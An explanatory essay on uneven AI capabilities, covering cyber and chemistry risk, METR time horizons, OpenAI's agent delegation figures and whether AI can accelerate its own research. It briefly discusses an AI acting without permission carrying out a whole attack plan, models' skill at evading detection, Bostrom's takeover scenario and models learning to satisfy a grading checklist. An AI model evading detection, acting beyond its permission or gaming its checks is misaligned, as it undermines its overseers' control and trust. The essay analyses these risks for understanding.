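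It is unclear whether defenders gain more than attackers. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works, whereas a defender has to write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. OpenAI wrote that these capabilities make weaknesses faster to find and easier to exploit, and it gave no figures for the benefit to defenders. The argument that defenders gain more is even weaker in chemistry, because a program that can find poisons can also find medicines, but most new medicines don't protect people from poison.

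Physical obstacles matter most in chemistry and biology. OpenAI described Astra's High rating in this area as a precaution, and wrote that further studies of people working in real laboratories might change it. Written questions about experiments are only a rough guide to whether a novice could do the experiments with a model's help. Software attacks face fewer physical obstacles, but institutions can still limit the damage. For example, a bank may be able to freeze suspicious payments, and a power company may be able to run equipment by hand.

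Many attacks also need more than one skill, which is why Morris and colleagues treat a rising floor as a warning sign. Irregular's tests offer some evidence of how well Astra combines cybersecurity skills. In challenges that each tested one skill, Astra averaged 100% at both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but only 52% at avoiding detection. In ten longer scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is therefore uneven even within its most dangerous field, but it has become much better at attacks that take many steps.

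### Do peaks or the floor matter more?

The answer depends on how much of the work the AI has to do.

| Who is acting | What the AI has to supply | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled team | The one step the team finds hard | The peak |
| A novice | Every step the novice can't do | The weakest of those steps |
| An AI system without permission | The whole plan | The floor across the plan |

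For cyberattacks by skilled people, the peak is the more urgent concern, because such people already exist and can make up for what the model does badly. For an AI that acts alone, one weak step can still stop the plan. In both of the lower rows, the floor depends only on the skills the plan requires, so Astra's mediocre chess doesn't lower it, but its 52% at evasion might.

Domain thresholds can take account of both a system's strengths and its weak spots. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity requires a model to find flaws and turn them into exploits without human help, so a model that was very good at the first step but could not do the second would not meet it. A jaggedness index would be less useful here because it doesn't show which skills are strong.

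Morris and colleagues expect dangerous peaks to become more likely as the floor rises, but warn that a sudden peak could surprise anyone who watches only the floor. Such a surprise occurred between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, when performance on the recent browser flaws jumped while the overall index barely changed.

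## Can uneven AI speed up AI research?

Uneven AI is probably speeding up AI research already, and the main outside estimate for one company in late 2026 was a speedup of about two times. This matters for risk because AI researchers can work on a model's weak spots. A system that was good mainly at coding and running experiments might help build a successor that was better at other things, as in the first stage of Bostrom's takeover scenario. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement, or RSI, when AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. The speed of RSI depends heavily on the parts of research that AI still does badly.

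### What OpenAI counted

In its November 2026 study, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often coding agents finished the tasks that its researchers had handed to them, without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gave these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
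| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI had described an earlier version of its method in a September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out tasks whose outcomes were uncertain, so the September figures provide little information about work that is hard to verify. The same may be true of the November figures, for which OpenAI used an updated method.

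OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in both March and October. If the share of easy tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall completion rate would rise from 23% to 46% even though the agents had not improved. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the completion rate. The September post described a shift towards longer and higher-level tasks, so the real improvement could be larger than the table shows.

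Agents can also be useful on tasks they can't finish alone. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. But people still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding product Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Similarly, Anthropic has reported that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but does much worse when it has to choose the goal.

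### Why benchmarks suggest much longer tasks

METR's time horizons, which differ greatly between fields, come from a fixed collection of tasks. METR estimates how long an expert would need for each task and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its usual form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

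METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including the judgement tasks on which models did poorly.

Naam's reconstruction of the benchmark trend gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026. His central estimates for internal work are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark horizon is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. His smaller ratios, 33 and 41, are fairer because they compare the same models.

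Twelve minutes may seem hard to square with agents that finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but most of the difference comes from the stricter success rate. OpenAI's October figures correspond to odds of success of 0.85 in the shorter band (0.46/0.54) and 0.54 in the longer one. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplied the odds by about 0.63. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. Working back along METR's curve from the middle of the shorter band, about 2.8 hours, gives:

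- a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours
- an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes

Two points are a weak basis for a curve, but the second result is close to Naam's estimate. The same agents can therefore have a horizon of hours or minutes, depending on how reliable they must be.

The measures also cover different work:

| Measure | Tasks | How success is judged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's completion rates | Real work that researchers chose to delegate | An AI classifier, counting only work done without help |
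| METR's time horizon | A fixed set, mostly software tasks | Mostly automatic checks |
| METR's new judgement tasks | Designing evaluations, scoring philosophical arguments | Staff ratings and comparison with people |

Naam argues that automatic checking favours clear-cut tasks. A company's task may depend on a decision nobody has made or a system the agent can't enter. Critics have replied that some internal tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 75% of them, so it would have no 80% horizon.

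Large ratios between horizons are also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If OpenAI's internal tasks follow the same pattern, a modest improvement could greatly increase a 12-minute horizon. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is evidence against such an easy increase.

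### The bottleneck formula

Even if agents get very good at some kinds of research work, the rest can hold up the whole project. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If eight weeks of work in a ten-week project become ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 weeks. The other two weeks don't change, so the whole project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster (10/2.8). Even if the eight weeks of work took no time at all, the other two weeks would remain, so the project could never become more than five times faster.

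When different parts speed up by different amounts, the formula becomes

S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ/sᵢ)

where fᵢ is each part's share of the original time. If half the work becomes ten times faster and the other half twice as fast, the average of the two factors is six. But the whole project is only 3.3 times faster, because the slower half now takes up most of the time. A system that sped up both halves sixfold would finish nearly twice as soon. For this reason, a spectacular result on one kind of research task can have a modest effect on progress.

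*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimated that AI sped up engineering by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by about 1.15 times. The formula gives this result if engineering made up about 35% of the work and nothing else got faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests a larger effect. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. If it accounted for all of the increase, and benchmark gains tracked the pace of research, then by the formula AI must have sped up at least 47% of the work (1 − 1/1.9).

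That condition is quite uncertain. METR could not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. invertedpassion (2026) added in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate. The estimate also concerns well-defined tasks, where models are strongest, so other work may have sped up much less.

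### Can companies get around the bottleneck?

The formula uses a fixed slow share, but that share can shrink. If AI took over three quarters of the slow work in the ten-week project, half a week of it would remain, and the project could go up to 20 times faster. The Rundown AI reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it doesn't measure how much faster the work got. Still, an increase that large in six months makes it unwise to assume that today's bottlenecks will stay the same size.

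Companies may also be able to use AI to speed up research substantially before they fully automate it. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

Researchers can also reorganise their work. A team that used to think hard before choosing one expensive experiment might let agents try twenty cheap versions and keep the best, which replaces some human judgement with trial and error. Agents can also free people to work on other bottlenecks. OpenAI's agents have become good at fixing problems with internal research software, and one team that used to hold office hours for such problems has stopped and moved on to other improvements.

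Finally, many agents can run at once. By October, OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent work per day, and more than two thirds of them ran at least four agents at once at their average daily peak. But in the formula this mainly raises s, the speed of the work that agents can already do. It can't raise the ceiling if one person still has to read all the results and decide what to try next. It may even add to that person's work, and some researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop".

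### Is computing power the real limit?

An agent may be able to write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each one needs chips to run. In September, OpenAI called computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so we can't tell how much of the increase agents caused.

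On 7 August, OpenAI limited where staff could run Astra because of early signs that it had critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready for the chips, as one would expect if computing power was scarce. These figures don't measure how useful those experiments were.

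OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, these answers mean that researchers valued a given percentage of computing power more than the same percentage of colleagues. But the question was hypothetical, and people often misjudge such trades.

In economists' terms, computing power and research labour may be substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a large supply of AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing smaller experiments. If they are complements, extra researchers soon add little without more chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in 2025 using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model pointed to substitutes, but a second model, which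 allowed for experiments needing to grow with the leading AI systems, pointed to complements. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work at full size.

Later evidence hasn't resolved the question. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. This suggests large gains are possible without ever-larger training runs. But finding better algorithms takes experiments, and Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

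According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR had observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He also noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of METR's assessment that bears most directly on chips.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As a rough illustration, suppose each gain in AI leads to a further gain r times as large, with no extra resources. The loop sustains itself only if r is at least 1. A loop five to ten times too weak has an r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the gains soon fade, and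 an initial improvement of 1 adds up to only 1/(1 − r), or between 1.11 and 1.25.

Naam wrote this in September and also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's November estimate weakens the case that AI was barely speeding anything up, but progress at twice the old rate is still compatible with a loop that needs more chips every year to keep going. Computing power is clearly a serious limit, but there is too little public evidence to establish that it is the tightest one.

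### Would faster research fix the tasks that are hard to verify?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects uneven AI to speed up AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argued that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which models already excel. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions. But an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and researchers can often find out by running experiments. Persistence and wide knowledge might be enough for that work. Patel thinks AI could match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

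The first step of his argument is better supported than the second. Models are already good at well-specified experiments, and many improvements to training have measurable results. But somebody still has to choose the experiments, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this badly. If trial and error can't replace good judgement about which experiments to run, the bottleneck formula will apply to AI research for some time.

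The second step is that better AI research would improve models at everything. One way it could do this is through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text. This loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. A better pretraining method could improve models at law, medicine or management, where no program can grade most work, as well as at code. Codex reportedly helped with GPT-6.2 Astra at this stage. However, even a much better method can't extract knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which Georgetown official can grant an exception.

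Another way is to make more tasks verifiable. invertedpassion describes an industry that builds training environments for AI companies. To teach a model about cross-border company buyouts, for example, a firm hires an expert to design a realistic case, with documents, spreadsheets and rules for scoring the result. AI agents can now help with every part of this, including interviewing the expert. A model good at coding could therefore help produce training for tasks it is weak at.

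The scores would only be as good as the rules, though. An expert can list the errors that a buyout plan must avoid, but it may take years to learn whether the buyout was wise. Agents can write the environment faster, but that doesn't shorten the wait. A model could also learn to satisfy the expert's checklist while missing something the expert never thought to include. invertedpassion expects even a superintelligence produced this way to be jagged.

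Faster AI research will therefore probably close some gaps much sooner than others. Models should improve quickly at some tasks they now do badly, such as reading clocks or operating unfamiliar software, because a team can generate examples and check the answers by computer. They will also get better at choosing a research direction or a company's strategy if general gains from pretraining carry over, but on current evidence progress on these tasks is likely to lag. For a while, faster research could make models more uneven, as performance on checkable tasks pulls further ahead.
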